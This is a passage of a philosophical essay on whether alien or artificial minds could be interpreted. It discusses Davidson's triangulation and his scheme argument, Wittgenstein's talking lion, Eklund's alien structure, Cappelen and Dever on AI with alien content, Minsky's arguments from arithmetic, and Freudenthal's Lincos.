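2. When a creature on its own reacts to a cow, the causes include the cow, the light from the cow and the changes in the creature's eyes. Nothing it does shows which of these it is thinking about.
3. When two creatures react in similar ways to a cow, and also react to each other's reactions, the two chains of causes meet at the cow.
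4. So a creature can have thoughts about the world only if it has interacted with another in this way, which for Davidson means that they have communicated.

If this is true, thinkers must be mostly right about simple matters, because their thoughts are about the things they usually react to together. It also implies that a radio sender with thoughts must have communicated with somebody, though not with us.

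Ludwig's main objection is that the two chains of causes meet in more than one place. Suppose two people watching the news on television gasp at the same moment. The picture on the screen caused both gasps, but so did the signal from the studio and the event the newsreader was reporting. We pick out the cause that stands out to us, and we decide which reactions count as similar. Ludwig says Davidson isn't entitled to rely on what stands out to us, because Davidson wanted to show that behaviour and physical causes alone determine what a creature is thinking about.

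Davidson could reply that some indeterminacy in thought is harmless, as Quine believed. But then a lone creature could have indeterminate thoughts too, as Ludwig points out, and it would not need a second creature in order to think. A defender might say instead that creatures can separate causes by interfering with them. If someone unplugs the television, the viewers' gasps stop although the televised event continues. This helps to show what the viewers were reacting to, but someone watching alone could do the same test, so it doesn't show that a second creature is needed.

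Ludwig concludes that interpreters assume others notice the same things they do and find the same things similar. This assumption is well supported for other humans, but he sees no reason why it must hold for every thinker. Animals that depend on smell or hearing notice different things than we do, and a creature might track changes in magnetic fields. The explorers began with the stones because falling stones can kill people, so a creature that stones couldn't hurt might never have mentioned them.

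Davidson also used triangulation to argue that only communication gives a creature the concept of objectivity, the idea that things may be other than they seem. He held that a creature can't have beliefs unless it understands that beliefs can be wrong. He compared its position to a surveyor's. A surveyor who sees a tower from one spot knows its direction but not its distance, which she can calculate by sighting the tower again from a second spot a known distance away. Davidson thought that someone bolted to the ground couldn't even make sense of the question of how far away the tower was. Similarly, he thought, a creature needs a second point of view to make sense of being wrong, and language connects the two points of view.

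Davidson introduced this comparison in 1982 in place of a proof. Ludwig argues that Davidson later took the conclusion for granted without ever establishing it. One person can have two points of view at different times. For example, someone thinks she sees a man on a hillside, walks towards him for two minutes, and finds a small withered tree. Since men don't turn into trees, she concludes on her own that she was wrong. We can also recognise another creature's point of view without sharing a language with it, as when a dog barks up the wrong tree because it believes the animal it was chasing is up there.

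Davidson would have disputed both examples. He said that without communication we would have no basis for the idea of being wrong, a thought he credited to Wittgenstein. A defender of Davidson could add that the walker has only reacted in one way and then in another, and that she must already have the idea of error to see the second reaction as a correction. This may be true, but Ludwig only has to show that the idea would have a use in a solitary life, and the hillside example shows that it would.

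Davidson doubted that the dog's supposed belief was definite enough, since it is unclear whether the dog believes that the animal is in the oak or in the oldest tree in sight. Ludwig replies that several human sentences could describe the dog's belief equally well, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit give different but correct numbers for the same temperature. Davidson had used this comparison himself. He also can't assume that only speakers have beliefs, since that is the conclusion he was arguing for.

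Ludwig seems to be right about this step. A being that had never communicated with anyone might still know that it could be wrong, and might have its own science. But it would have had no practice in finding out that someone had misunderstood it.

### The talking lion

The reactions that Ludwig thinks interpreters take for granted were among Wittgenstein's main subjects. He imagined someone who naturally responds to pointing by looking in the direction from fingertip to wrist, and whom we therefore couldn't correct by pointing. Most people don't have to learn which way to look, and nobody could teach anyone a word without many reactions like this.

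Wittgenstein famously wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that "If a lion could talk, we wouldn't be able to understand it", in the translation quoted in *If an alien could talk* (2026). Many readers connect this remark with his idea of a form of life. He held that people who share a language agree in their form of life, which is different from agreeing in their opinions. For example, two builders may disagree about whether a wall is three metres long, but both know how to settle it with a tape measure. If people stretched the tape whenever they liked the wall's owner, they would no longer be measuring, and it would be unclear what "three metres" meant.

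Humans and lions both hunt, rest, fight and look after their young, so one reading of Wittgenstein's remark about a talking lion seems too strong. On that reading, we couldn't translate the lion's sentences at all, because words have meaning only within a way of living and the lion's is too different from ours. John Aspinall, who kept a private zoo, remarked that Wittgenstein clearly hadn't spent much time with lions. Daniel Dennett thought we would understand a talking lion perfectly well, but that it would be so unusual that it could tell us little about other lions.

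On a more modest reading of the lion remark, we might translate every word the lion says and still have no idea why it said them. Shortly before the remark, Wittgenstein describes visitors to a country with very strange traditions who have mastered the language but still can't understand the people, or "find our feet with them" in the usual translation. He adds that this is not because they don't know what the people are saying to themselves. Imagine that the lion watches a herd of zebra for an hour and then says, with apparently great satisfaction, "That one was yesterday". We know what each word means, but not whether this is a boast, a joke or an apology.

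The second reading fits the surrounding text better, though the remark is too short to prove it. It also makes the lion a different problem from Nagel's bat, where the difficulty is that another creature's experiences are hidden. The visitors' difficulty is that they don't know what the people around them find funny or insulting, or what those people would accept as an apology. Stanley Cavell, an American philosopher who developed Wittgenstein's ideas, thought that speech depends on sharing such responses, and that no deeper rules guarantee that we do.

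Wittgenstein also imagined an explorer, and wrote that we interpret an unknown language by relying on the behaviour humans have in common. He then imagined people who go about ordinary human business, and whose actions make sense, but whose sounds have no regular connection with what they do. The sounds have some use, because if one of these people is gagged, their activities fall into confusion. Wittgenstein thought there was too little regularity here to call the sounds a language.

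Davidson would probably have agreed, so the two philosophers are closer than a slogan about beliefs and practices would suggest. They differ on where an interpreter should look first. Davidson's interpreter below the cliff asks what is true when the creature flashes, while a follower of Wittgenstein would look at how other creatures respond. The flash is probably a warning if they scatter, but it may be a call to collect building stone if they come running with baskets. A falling stone could cause the flash in both cases, so an explorer who knew only that "A stone is falling" was true each time could not tell whether the flash was a warning or a call.

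In *On being "Other-minded"* (2003), José Medina uses Wittgenstein to argue against the view, which he traces to Davidson, that we can know in advance that there are no beings whose actions and utterances are unintelligible to us. He objects that this view is cognitivist (roughly, it treats understanding as a matter of beliefs and reasoning) and objectivist (it gives too large a role to agreement about an objective world). Medina wants an account of intelligibility based on action and social life, in which understanding depends on context and there is no limit set in advance on what we could come to find intelligible.

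The charge that Davidson's account is too intellectual is only partly fair. His interpreter has to make sense of actions as well as sentences, and two creatures reacting to a cow and to each other are already doing something social. But the principle of charity is little help in interpreting jokes, greetings or orders, which aren't true or false, so an interpreter who knew every truth the lion accepted might still miss most of what it was doing with words.

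Medina's other objection is stronger. Davidson shows that if we can't interpret a creature's sounds, we have no evidence from interpretation that it is speaking, but it doesn't follow that the creature isn't speaking. To conclude that, he has to assume that an interpreter could find out whatever a speaker means, which is close to what he set out to prove. He used a similar assumption in his argument against wholly different conceptual schemes. Medina's view also has a practical advantage. Explorers who fail to interpret a creature for a year could still learn to understand it by living alongside it, so they would be wrong to conclude that there was nothing to understand.

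### Two strangers with one task

Andy Weir's novel *Project Hail Mary* (2021) provides a longer test case. Ryland Grace, a human, and Rocky, an alien engineer, meet in a distant solar system, where each has come to find a remedy for a microbe that is draining energy from his home star. Each would die in the other's atmosphere, so they communicate across a transparent screen that lets sound through. Rocky speaks in sequences of musical notes, which Grace records with a computer to build a dictionary. Both can hear, but Grace locates things mainly by sight, while Rocky can't sense light and relies on sound.

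*If an alien could talk* applies the principle of charity to Grace and Rocky. It argues that charity would help little if they began with general conversation, because their lives are so different that Grace would hardly know which truths to match with Rocky's words. They begin instead with physics, chemistry and engineering, where Grace already knows many of the truths that Rocky is likely to state. It also helps that Rocky's science resembles an earlier stage of human science. For example, he doesn't know about relativity, and his people have no computers.

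An alien might instead have a science as advanced as ours but organised around quite different concepts. *If an alien could talk* suggests that a human and the alien could then fall back on procedures and their results, or on practical goals. In the novel, the two need a chain that can lower a collecting device into a planet's atmosphere. They can test a link's strength by pulling on it, even if their theories of matter differ.

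The chain could also serve as the shared object in Davidson's triangulation. Grace sees it, Rocky hears its shape, and each can notice what the other does when a link breaks. But they can't triangulate on everything. If Grace pointed to a red warning on a flat screen, Rocky would perceive only a smooth panel, and might take Grace's word for "danger" to mean "glass". They would probably discover the mistake the next time Grace used the word somewhere without a screen.

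A follower of Wittgenstein would give more of the credit for Grace and Rocky's communication to the work they do together. They build things, wait for each other, hand over tools and try again when something fails. Each can tell from what the other does next whether a request was understood. The shared task gives their first words a use before either knows much about what the other believes. Physics alone might not be enough, because two beings could agree on the mass of a chain and still not know whether a remark about it was a report, a complaint or a request for help.

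By the end of the novel, the two converse fluently, and Rocky understands sadness and sarcasm, or has found something close enough in his own life. *If an alien could talk* explains this by supposing that both have something like desire and discomfort and are aware of their goals as their own. They could then match some of their concepts imperfectly, as English speakers match "happiness" with the French *bonheur*, and accept occasional misunderstandings. A human who settled permanently among aliens might eventually stop needing to match concepts.

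A listener can translate a statement correctly without understanding the reason for it. When Rocky insists on watching Grace sleep, Grace can translate the offer, but it sounds unsettling to a human. To understand it, he needs to know that Rocky's people can't be woken while they sleep, and that they watch over each other for this reason. He could have learned all the physics Rocky knows without learning either fact.

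In *Project Hail Mary*, Weir decided that Grace and Rocky would succeed in communicating, so the novel isn't evidence that a real meeting would go well. He also made it easier by giving them the same problem to solve. If Rocky had come to that star to mourn someone, or to do something humans have no word for, the two would still have shared the same physics, but Grace might not have known what to ask him first.

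## Whether a language could be untranslatable into ours

By the end of the novel *Project Hail Mary*, the human Grace and the alien Rocky have rough equivalents for nearly every word they exchange. A stranger possibility is a language whose speakers divide up the world so differently that nothing they say has an equivalent in ours. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that the idea of such a language makes no sense.

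### Davidson's argument against conceptual schemes

People who believe in untranslatable languages often speak of conceptual schemes, meaning systems of categories through which different cultures or species organise their experience. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf claimed that Hopi, a Native American language, contained a metaphysics so unlike ours that nobody could calibrate it with English. Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, observed that Whorf nevertheless used English to explain what Hopi sentences meant. Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, said that scientists in different traditions live in different worlds, and then described the older worlds in modern terms. Davidson accepted differences of this size but doubted that a scheme could differ from ours so much that we couldn't describe it.

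His argument, in steps, is this:

1. Two groups have different conceptual schemes only if we can't translate the language of one into the language of the other.
2. If we could translate no significant part of what some beings utter, we would need another reason to call it a language.
3. The usual reason is that their language, like ours, organises the world or fits experience.
4. To organise the world is to sort the things in it, and we could partly translate a language that sorted the same things as ours. To fit all possible experience is just to be true.
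5. So a wholly alien language would have to be largely true but untranslatable.
6. We don't understand what it is for the sentences of a language to be true independently of translating them. So the idea of a wholly untranslatable language makes no sense.
7. We can recognise a partial failure of translation only against a background of shared beliefs and successful translations.
8. Even then, no evidence can force us to say that the others have different concepts and not merely different opinions.
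9. So we could never be in a position to judge that others had concepts radically different from ours.

Davidson used a closet to illustrate the point about organising. Someone can organise a closet by arranging the shoes and shirts in it, but would be baffled if told to organise the closet itself and not the things in it.

To illustrate a partial failure of translation, Davidson imagined two friends watching a ketch sail by. A ketch and a yawl both have two masts and differ in where the smaller one stands. One friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." If he has good eyesight and a clear view, he probably uses the word "yawl" a little differently, and hasn't misjudged where the mast is. The other friend can work this out because they agree about nearly everything else, including that there is a boat. With strangers, it may be harder to tell an unusual belief from an unusual use of a word.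 Suppose our best translation has them saying that rocks are alive. They may have an odd belief about rocks, or their word may cover more than our word "alive" does. Davidson thought we could describe the difference either way.

He did allow that one language may have a word whose range no word or phrase in another language matches, and that we can notice this gap because the sentences around it translate well. He also warned against concluding that all speakers share a single scheme, because he thought that if we can't make sense of saying that schemes differ, we can't make sense of saying that they are all the same.

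### The premise about truth

The argument rests mainly on the claim that truth depends on translation, because that claim connects being a language to being translatable by us. Davidson knew of a shorter argument, that any evidence we could never interpret an activity is also evidence that the activity isn't speech. He believed its conclusion but wouldn't simply assume it, since that would amount to defining a language as something we can translate.

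He based the claim on Convention T, Tarski's test for the kind of theory that Davidson wanted interpreters to build. A theory of this kind written in English must state when each foreign sentence is true by giving an English translation of it, as "it is raining" translates "Es regnet". If a language had no translation into English, nobody could write such a theory for it in English. Davidson thought that Convention T captured our best intuition about how we use the concept of truth, and he saw little hope of separating truth from translation.

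This argument seems to prove less than Davidson needs. Convention T is a test of whether a theory of truth is a good one, and it doesn't imply that a sentence can be true only if someone could state such a theory in English. Nobody has deciphered Linear A, a script of ancient Crete, but some of the surviving tablets are probably true records of what was in a storeroom. Davidson could answer that the tablets are translatable and we merely lack the evidence. He may be right, but we already apply "true" to sentences we haven't translated, so he needs a further reason why we couldn't apply it to sentences we could never translate.

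Davidson discussed a case in which we can translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but we can't translate Plutonian. This could happen if small losses added up. If each language in a chain could express nine-tenths of what the previous one could, with the losses falling at random, about 35 per cent would survive ten steps and half a per cent would survive fifty. Davidson replied that we would have to ask how we knew that the Saturnian was translating anything. If she told us so, we would wonder whether we had understood her.

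If we had only just started to learn Saturnian, we could fairly doubt that we had correctly translated the Saturnians' word for "translate" when they told us that Plutonian could not be translated into our language. But if we had traded and argued with them for a century without trouble, that claim alone would be a strange reason to start doubting our translation. We would have the same sort of reason to believe them as we have to believe any other expert.

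Davidson's argument is stronger when there is no go-between. We might still notice that the sounds mattered, as they do for the people Wittgenstein imagined, whose activities fall into confusion when one of them is gagged. But sounds could matter to an activity without being speech, just as oil matters to an engine. To show that the sounds were speech, we would want to connect some of them with what the speakers believed or wanted, and we would then have begun to translate.

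### People who could never understand

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel took Davidson's claim about languages to commit him to idealism, the view that whatever exists must be something we could conceive. Nagel called this idea "crazily self-important" at first sight, given what small pieces of the universe we are.

Nagel's reply begins with people who will always have the mental age of a nine-year-old. They can't grasp some truths that other people can, and no amount of teaching would change this. He then imagines beings as far above him in understanding as he is above those people. Such beings might grasp truths that we never could.

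Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, objects that Nagel only explains why Davidson's view is hard to believe. Davidson departed from common sense because of the argument from Tarski, which Nagel doesn't discuss. Edward compares Nagel to someone who answers determinists by explaining why people believe in free will.

Edward also distinguishes two claims that Nagel treated as one: that we could never understand some truths, and that our language can't express them. He imagines a child who knows the rules of chess and watches a player resign. The adults explain that the other player could have forced checkmate in four moves. They use only words the child knows, such as "king" and "move", and demonstrate on the board, but this child will never be able to follow explanations that complex. So a person's language may express a truth that the person can't understand. Davidson could agree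 that superior beings know things we could never conceive, and still maintain that our language has sentences that express those things.

This answers the charge that Davidson is an idealist, but it doesn't cover every case. Suppose everyone in a community permanently had a mental age of nine, and they spoke a language of their own. They would lack words for compound interest or natural selection, and if nobody could teach them the concepts, their language would probably never acquire the words. A philosopher among them who claimed that every sentence of every language could be translated into theirs would be wrong, and we have no good reason to think we are in a better position to make that claim about our own language.

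Nagel's reply therefore defeats a strong form of the view, on which we could translate everything any being could say, but not the weaker form, on which we must be able to translate something. The nine-year-olds and the adults could still talk about bread, rain and dogs, and the nine-year-olds could recognise from those conversations that the adults were also saying things the children didn't understand. Davidson's remarks about gaps suggest that the weaker form was closer to what he needed.

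### Languages built on a different plan

The adults' extra words would still be nouns, verbs and adjectives. In *The metaphysics of talking to aliens*, the philosopher Matti Eklund is interested in languages that differ from ours more deeply. He first sets aside differences of format. Aliens might communicate by electric impulses or smells, but a smell could in principle mean just what an English sentence means. He then considers a language from a story by Jorge Luis Borges that has no nouns. Where we would say that the moon rose above the river, its speakers say something like "upward behind the onstreaming it mooned". Even this language is too familiar for his purposes, because it relies on verbs, which we have too.

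In his book *Alien Structure* (2024), Eklund calls a language alien if its expressions have different kinds of meaning from ours, or combine in different ways. In our sentence "Socrates is wise", a name picks out an object and a predicate ascribes a property to it, so the sentence presents the world as containing objects with properties. New vocabulary alone doesn't make a language alien. "Electron" was once a new word, but it works much like "pebble". Alien structure is any structure in reality that only an alien language could present, if any language could.

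Anyone who says what the other job would be has to do so in a human language, which suggests that a human language can represent the supposedly alien structure after all. If nobody can say, it is unclear what we are being asked to imagine. Davidson had pointed out a similar problem in Whorf, who claimed that Hopi and English could not be calibrated but used English to convey what Hopi sentences meant.

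Eklund's solution is to distinguish describing from presenting. "There are no dinosaurs" and "The number of dinosaurs is zero" are plausibly true because of the same facts. But the second sentence seems to introduce an extra object, a number, so one might think the first mirrors the facts better. In Eklund's view, English can describe alien structure, for example by saying that it involves something other than objects, but can't present it, because no English sentence has the right form to mirror it.

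Richardson (2026), in *How to Speak an Alien Language*, thinks we could get round this limit with a strategy known as piggybacking. If angels use the word "flurg", we could introduce our own word, F, and stipulate that it refers to whatever "flurg" refers to. Detectives do the same when they name an unknown robber. Eklund had already considered this strategy and objected that F wouldn't represent the thing the way the angels' word does.

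Richardson replies that nothing in a symbol itself determines which structure it displays. If we decided that the crossbar of the letter "A" stands for Socrates and the rest of the letter for being wise, the whole letter would display the same structure as "Socrates is wise". This works because a structure-preserving map h pairs the parts of one system with the parts of another so that h(a ∗ b) = h(a) ∗ h(b), which means that combining two parts and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the parts first. Richardson proposes that we could likewise stipulate that F has whatever logical form it needs to mirror reality as well as "flurg" does.

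The example of the letter "A" doesn't carry over well to the angels, though, because we already understand both sides of its map. Richardson admits that he can't construct a map for an alien logical form, since that would presume that our terms can capture it. He says that the stipulation may be impossible in practice but that nothing seems to rule it out in principle. However, stipulating what we want a word to express is not enough to make it express that.

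Richardson's second proposal is more convincing because it puts the difference in the mind instead of the language. He distinguishes direct understanding, in which we hear a sentence and immediately believe or consider what it says, from indirect understanding, in which we know that the sentence means such and such. We could know that "flurg" refers to whatever the angels use it for without having the thought an angel has on hearing it. On this account, a language is alien if understanding all of it directly requires mental resources that human languages don't use, or use only in very different ways.

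This resolves the tension fairly well, since we can talk about the things that angels talk about and still be missing something. If bats had a language that one could understand directly only by forming sonar images, Nagel's limit on our imagination would also limit our understanding of their sentences. But a language that is alien in this sense may still be learnable. Richardson's example is a language that requires mental imagery. It counts as alien if human languages don't require such imagery, yet a person with a good visual imagination might learn to understand it directly.

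### Machines with alien content

We already have machines that classify things in ways nobody taught them. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) argue that artificial systems could have alien contents, which means they could represent things that no human language expresses.

They imagine a community where people have started dying younger and nobody knows why. Researchers give a data-mining system medical records, weather patterns, crime reports, traffic data and much else. It finds a crucial factor and points to several examples, including some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor might be a known disease, or it might fall under none of our categories, in which case we wouldn't know what sort of thing to look for.

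The system still sorts things into those that have a feature and those that don't, so this isn't yet an alien language in Eklund's sense. Cappelen and Dever's map-making system comes closer. It redesigns its methods until its maps mix spatial, temporal and political relations and no longer use anything like names or predicates. At some point we might be unable to recognise them as maps. Content could also be alien even when the words are familiar, because a program's output "Lucie is high risk" may not mean that Lucie is high risk.

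What such a program means depends on its metasemantics, the facts that make its words mean what they do. According to one theory, our name "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because a chain of uses leads back to him. Other theories appeal to speakers' intentions or to conventions. Cappelen and Dever think that a machine's words could get their meaning in a quite different way. Their example is GPT-3, an early language model whose training text came largely from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Perhaps what GPT-3 means by "snow is white" depends partly on how Common Crawl extracts and stores text. Alien metasemantics and alien content are independent, so a machine's words could have either without the other.

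If anything at all could give an object meaning, however, we could find messages everywhere. Cappelen and Dever imagine Alex, who says that a pet rock is telling us that it is snowing. When Beth objects that the rock has no beliefs and takes part in no conventions, Alex answers that rocks get their meaning from the position of their quartz crystals. To explain why this is unconvincing, Cappelen and Dever compare meaning to a recession. Creatures without money could have a recession if their bartering slowed, but a shared need for haircuts couldn't count as one, because a recession is a slowing of economic growth. Likewise, an alien metasemantics has to be able to produce content. If contents are conditions under which something is true, the metasemantics has to respond to differences between situations, and the position of the crystals doesn't.

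When the contents are too strange for that test, Cappelen and Dever suggest considering what we use contents for, which is to explain what a being does and judge whether it is doing it well. They imagine a system that guides the world economy and whose outputs seem to represent probabilities over strategies in certain games. We would have reason to accept this interpretation if it helped us make sense of how well the system was guiding the economy. Their approach still relies on a shared role for contents, though not on shared contents.

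They also give two replies to the followers of Quine and Davidson who think that we could always translate. First, we might apply the method and recognise that a being was classifying objects intelligently, but still find that none of our categories matched its own. Second, the method might fail because it depends on finding beliefs, desires or rational action, and a machine may have none of these. The first reply describes the kind of gap that Davidson accepted. The second is stronger, but a follower of Davidson could say that a machine without beliefs is an instrument, not a speaker. Systems that plan and carry out long tasks also give an interpreter more behaviour to explain than GPT-3 did.

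### Communicating without shared content

Cappelen and Dever propose two ways to deal with a being whose contents we lack, bridging and integration. In bridging, we find a content of our own that can stand in for the alien one. The substitute may be similar to the alien content or a part of it, much as a description of a painting captures some of what the painting shows. It may also play a similar role. For example, "ouch" expresses pain without stating anything, while "I am in pain" is a statement. A being that only made statements could treat our "ouch" as "I am in pain" and usually respond sensibly, though it would be mistaken if it accused us of having said something false. Cappelen and Dever accept that bridging may not be communication in the strict sense.

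In integration, we take the alien content into our language. The easy way is to define a new word, such as "gloobish", as "having the feature that the system picks out when its red light flashes". Cappelen and Dever think we learn almost nothing this way. We could define "iliadic" as whatever the opening words of the *Iliad* mean in Greek and still not know that the poem begins with anger. They would prefer "gloobish" to mean the feature itself, so that our deference to the system explains only how the word got that meaning. They aren't sure this is possible, because we normally defer to people who know more than we do, and a machine may not know anything.

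The case of the falling lifespans shows what each method might achieve. Suppose the system flags 500 of the town's 10,000 residents, and officials notice that 400 of those 500 work at night. Another 200 night workers aren't flagged. "Works at night" is a useful bridge, but it misses 100 flagged people, includes 200 unflagged ones, and doesn't cover the birds or the weather. The officials can also bridge by role. They know the system's job is to find out why people are dying younger, so they can treat a flag as advice on where to look. If they change one thing at a time in the flagged places and people start to live longer, they have coordinated with the system without translating its output.

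To try integration, the officials could show doctors thousands of flagged and unflagged cases, then ask them to sort 200 new residents, half of them flagged, without seeing the system's verdicts. Guessing would give about 100 correct answers. If the doctors got 190 right, and could do as well with birds and weather, they could reasonably claim to have learned what "gloobish" means, even if they couldn't define it. But the doctors would then share the content, so it would no longer be alien. Of the two methods, only bridging works without shared content, and here it gives the officials a rough substitute without explaining why the system groups a patient with a flock of birds.

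The case also partly supports Davidson. The officials can investigate the strange category only because they and the system both deal with residents, birds and weather, which the officials can identify in ordinary terms. The map-making system would offer much less to start from.

How closely an alien concept must match ours depends on what we use it for. Cappelen and Dever discuss Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. A system without our concept of harm couldn't follow exactly that rule, though it might have a similar concept. If the two concepts agreed in 99 cases out of 100, that would be more than enough for finding out where people were dying young, but the remaining case might be the one where we most needed the rule. Cappelen and Dever suggest checking whether facts about human flourishing determine what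 the alien concept means. This would help, but it wouldn't be enough, because an insurance company's concept of a profitable customer also depends on facts about who stays healthy, and it would be a bad guide to what harms people.

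## Mathematics and shared problems as common ground

People who design messages to extraterrestrials usually begin with arithmetic, for at least two reasons. One is that a concept of four can't be slightly different from ours, whereas an alien concept of harm might agree with ours in 99 cases out of 100. If a being's word doesn't stand for the number that follows three and equals twice two, we shouldn't translate it as "four". The other is that any being able to receive the message has probably solved some of the same problems we have, and may have arrived at the same ideas in the process.

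### Why other minds might have our ideas

In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, Minsky (1985) argued that we will be able to converse with aliens who want to cooperate, because they will think in ways similar to ours. He admitted that his arguments were very weak, and he restricted the claim to beings that can quickly solve new and hard problems. He didn't expect to talk to coral animals, which build on a larger scale than the pyramids, because evolution took an immense time to arrive at their methods.

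Minsky's first argument, from economy, is that every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials, so it needs to keep track of what is where, what changes what, and what it is trying to bring about. He concluded that any intelligence will have symbols for objects, causes and goals. He thought these notions evolve easily and that no alternative would evolve as easily.

Minsky argued that an alien could hardly learn if it took in whole scenes at once, without dividing them into things. If a scene has 50 features, each present or absent, there are more than a quadrillion (2⁵⁰) possible combinations. A creature that remembered only whole scenes would almost never meet the same one twice. If it groups some features together as a predator, it can use what it learned about predators at one pool when it reaches another.

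This is a good argument that a learner must group features somehow, but it doesn't show that every learner must group them as we do, since Quine's rabbit stages are as predictable as rabbits. Minsky went further and guessed that nouns, verbs and embedded clauses reflect how any general intelligence has to think. If he is right, few evolved beings will speak a language with the alien structure that interests Eklund, though such a language could still exist.

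### Arithmetic and the simplest machines

Minsky called his second argument sparseness. He claimed that some ideas have no simple alternatives nearby, so any mind that searches through simple ideas will find the same ones. His main evidence came from an experiment with his student Daniel Bobrow on Turing machines. A Turing machine is an imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time, according to a finite list of rules. Minsky and Bobrow wrote down such lists one after another and looked at what the first few thousand machines did.

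Some of the machines stopped, many erased their input, and most soon fell into an endless loop. The few that did anything interesting all repeatedly made a string of symbols one symbol longer. Minsky took this for a primitive form of counting. He concluded that a machine that counted in a similar but different way would have to be much more complicated, so an evolving mind would come across ordinary counting many times before it found the alternative.

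Minsky also tried to alter arithmetic by hand. Suppose we leave out the number 4 and count 1, 2, 3, 5. Two and two must now make 5, so "5" has become a new name for four and nothing else has changed. Or suppose we decide that 139 and 145 are the same number. If we subtract 139 from both, 0 equals 6, and then 4 plus 5, which is 9, equals 3. Minsky argues that arithmetic is this rigid because there are very few short lists of rules, and each has endless consequences. If we change one consequence, usually no short list produces the new set.

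The experiment supports this less firmly than Minsky suggests. On one common way of counting Turing machines with two symbols, there are 64 with one internal state, 20,736 with two and nearly 17 million with three, so a few thousand is a very small sample. The kind of machine may also have influenced the result, because adding another mark is one of the simplest things a machine that writes on tape can do endlessly. Another kind of machine might have a different simplest activity. Translating a program for another kind of machine adds at most a fixed amount to its length, but with programs this short, that amount could exceed the length of the original program.

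Minsky also called number systems in which 0 equals 6 useless for keeping track of real things. Yet we use this kind of system, with 12 in place of 6, whenever we say that five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. A species whose life depended on tides might learn this sort of arithmetic first. It would probably still need ordinary counting, if only to count the tides. The example therefore weakens Minsky's claim about what comes first more than his claim about what every intelligence will eventually find.

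We can't learn much about more complicated ideas from sparseness. Minsky hoped it would extend to some ideas about trade, biology and memory, but he accepted that it must fail somewhere, because complicated things have many variants. He added that we are bad at judging which of our ideas are simple. For example, standing on two feet feels easy but takes a great deal of machinery in the brain.

Minsky's larger concession was that his arguments may hold only for the early stages of a mind's development, when beings still care about survival, communication and control of the physical world. We might be unable to understand what matters to aliens who have evolved far beyond us. He hoped that even they would keep some account of the space and time they used, and that we could talk to them about that. This concession may cover most of the aliens we are likely to hear from. Humans have had radio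 for little more than a century, so a civilisation that has been transmitting for long enough to be noticed is probably much older than ours.

### Teaching a language by radio

Even if aliens know arithmetic, they don't know our signs for it. The mathematician Hans Freudenthal tried to solve this problem in *Lincos* (1960), whose title is short for *lingua cosmica*. He describes how the lessons would work in *Towards a Cosmic Language* (1980), a reprint of a 1958 article. The sender can't point at anything and may have to wait centuries for a reply, so the message has to include its own examples.

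The sender starts with numbers, transmitting four pulses to show the number four. Freudenthal then warns that an arithmetic example can have more than one reading, even when one seems obvious. Suppose the sender transmits four pulses, an unknown signal POF, two pulses, another unknown signal RIK, and six pulses. This could mean "four plus two equals six", but it could also mean "four equals two subtracted from six", with POF as "equals" and RIK as "subtracted from". A second example, with two, one and three pulses, fits both readings too.

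Freudenthal's remedy is to introduce one doubtful word at a time. The sender transmits four pulses, then RIK, then four more pulses, and repeats the pattern with other numbers until the receiver concludes that RIK means "equals". The sender can then safely introduce "plus", and can teach "greater than" and "less than" in the same way. In *Were it Perfect, Would it Work Better?*, Bassi gives the book's order, which is slightly different and starts with "greater than". The sender then replaces the pulses with binary numerals, because aliens without ten fingers may not count in tens.

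Teaching variables takes a longer series of formulas. The sender transmits 3 + 7 = 7 + 3, then 3 + 11 = 11 + 3 and several more like them, and finally 3 + A = A + 3. The receiver is supposed to see that A stands for any number, but he could also take it as the name of one particular number. He couldn't discover this mistake without seeing A in other formulas, because 3 + A = A + 3 is true whichever number A names. To teach "implies", the sender transmits pairs of formulas in which the second always follows from the first, with the new word between them.

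Bassi points out that Freudenthal deliberately gives no formal definition of a number. The intuitionist Brouwer was Freudenthal's mentor, and Shells and Pebbles' *A Genealogy of Freudenthal’s Lincos, Part II* (2026) argues that Freudenthal's relationship with intuitionism was pivotal for Lincos. Intuitionists regard mathematics as a mental activity, so it would be natural for someone close to them to begin by getting the receiver to count. The Cosmic Call, a later message to the stars, also began with arithmetic, followed by exponents and then variables, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Annotated Cosmic Call Primer*.

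### Guessing that there is a lesson

The receiver has to guess that somebody is teaching him something, because no sentence of Lincos can convey this. Freudenthal assumes that listeners will recognise the signals as a language and not as "a celestial harmony", but they also have to work out what the sentences are for. Anyone who can count already knows that four equals four, so a receiver who looked for news in that sentence might decide that he was listening to a ritual or a faulty machine.

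Once the receiver guesses that the message is a lesson, he can draw much stronger conclusions from the examples. Suppose he wonders whether RIK means "is no greater than" instead of "equals". The numbers from one to ten form 55 pairs in which the first number is no greater than the second, and the two numbers are equal in only ten of those pairs. If the sender picked ten such pairs at random, every pair would contain two equal numbers only about once in 25 million times. So the receiver can be nearly certain that RIK means "equals", provided the sentences are true and the sender is choosing fair examples of how the word works. This is a form of Davidson's charity, with the further assumption that the speaker is trying to be helpful.

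The receiver can also test his guesses against what comes next. If he has misunderstood "plus", later sums will come out wrong. This works well for arithmetic, but the third part of Lincos deals with behaviour, where it is harder to say what would count as a wrong result.

Since the sender can't yet mention bodies or places, the behaviour consists of scripted conversations about mathematics. In an example that Bassi takes from the book, a character called Ha asks another, Hb, which number multiplied by four makes ten. Hb answers 10/4 and then 1/4, and Ha says "Mal" each time. When Hb answers 5/2, Ha says "Ben". From many such scenes, the receiver is supposed to infer that Ha and Hb are speakers and that "Ben" and "Mal" express approval and disapproval. The words can't mean "true" and "false", because 10/4 is a correct answer. Ha rejects it because it isn't in lowest terms.

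This scene shows fairly precisely how much a shared mathematics would help. The receiver could translate the question and all three answers, and could prove that 10/4 and 5/2 are the same number. He would be following the kind of reason that leads from one step of a proof to the next. But arithmetic doesn't explain why anyone would object to 10/4. The objection is a custom of human classrooms, and a species without classrooms might think Ha was being uncooperative. The scene also doesn't show what it is like for Hb to be told he is wrong.

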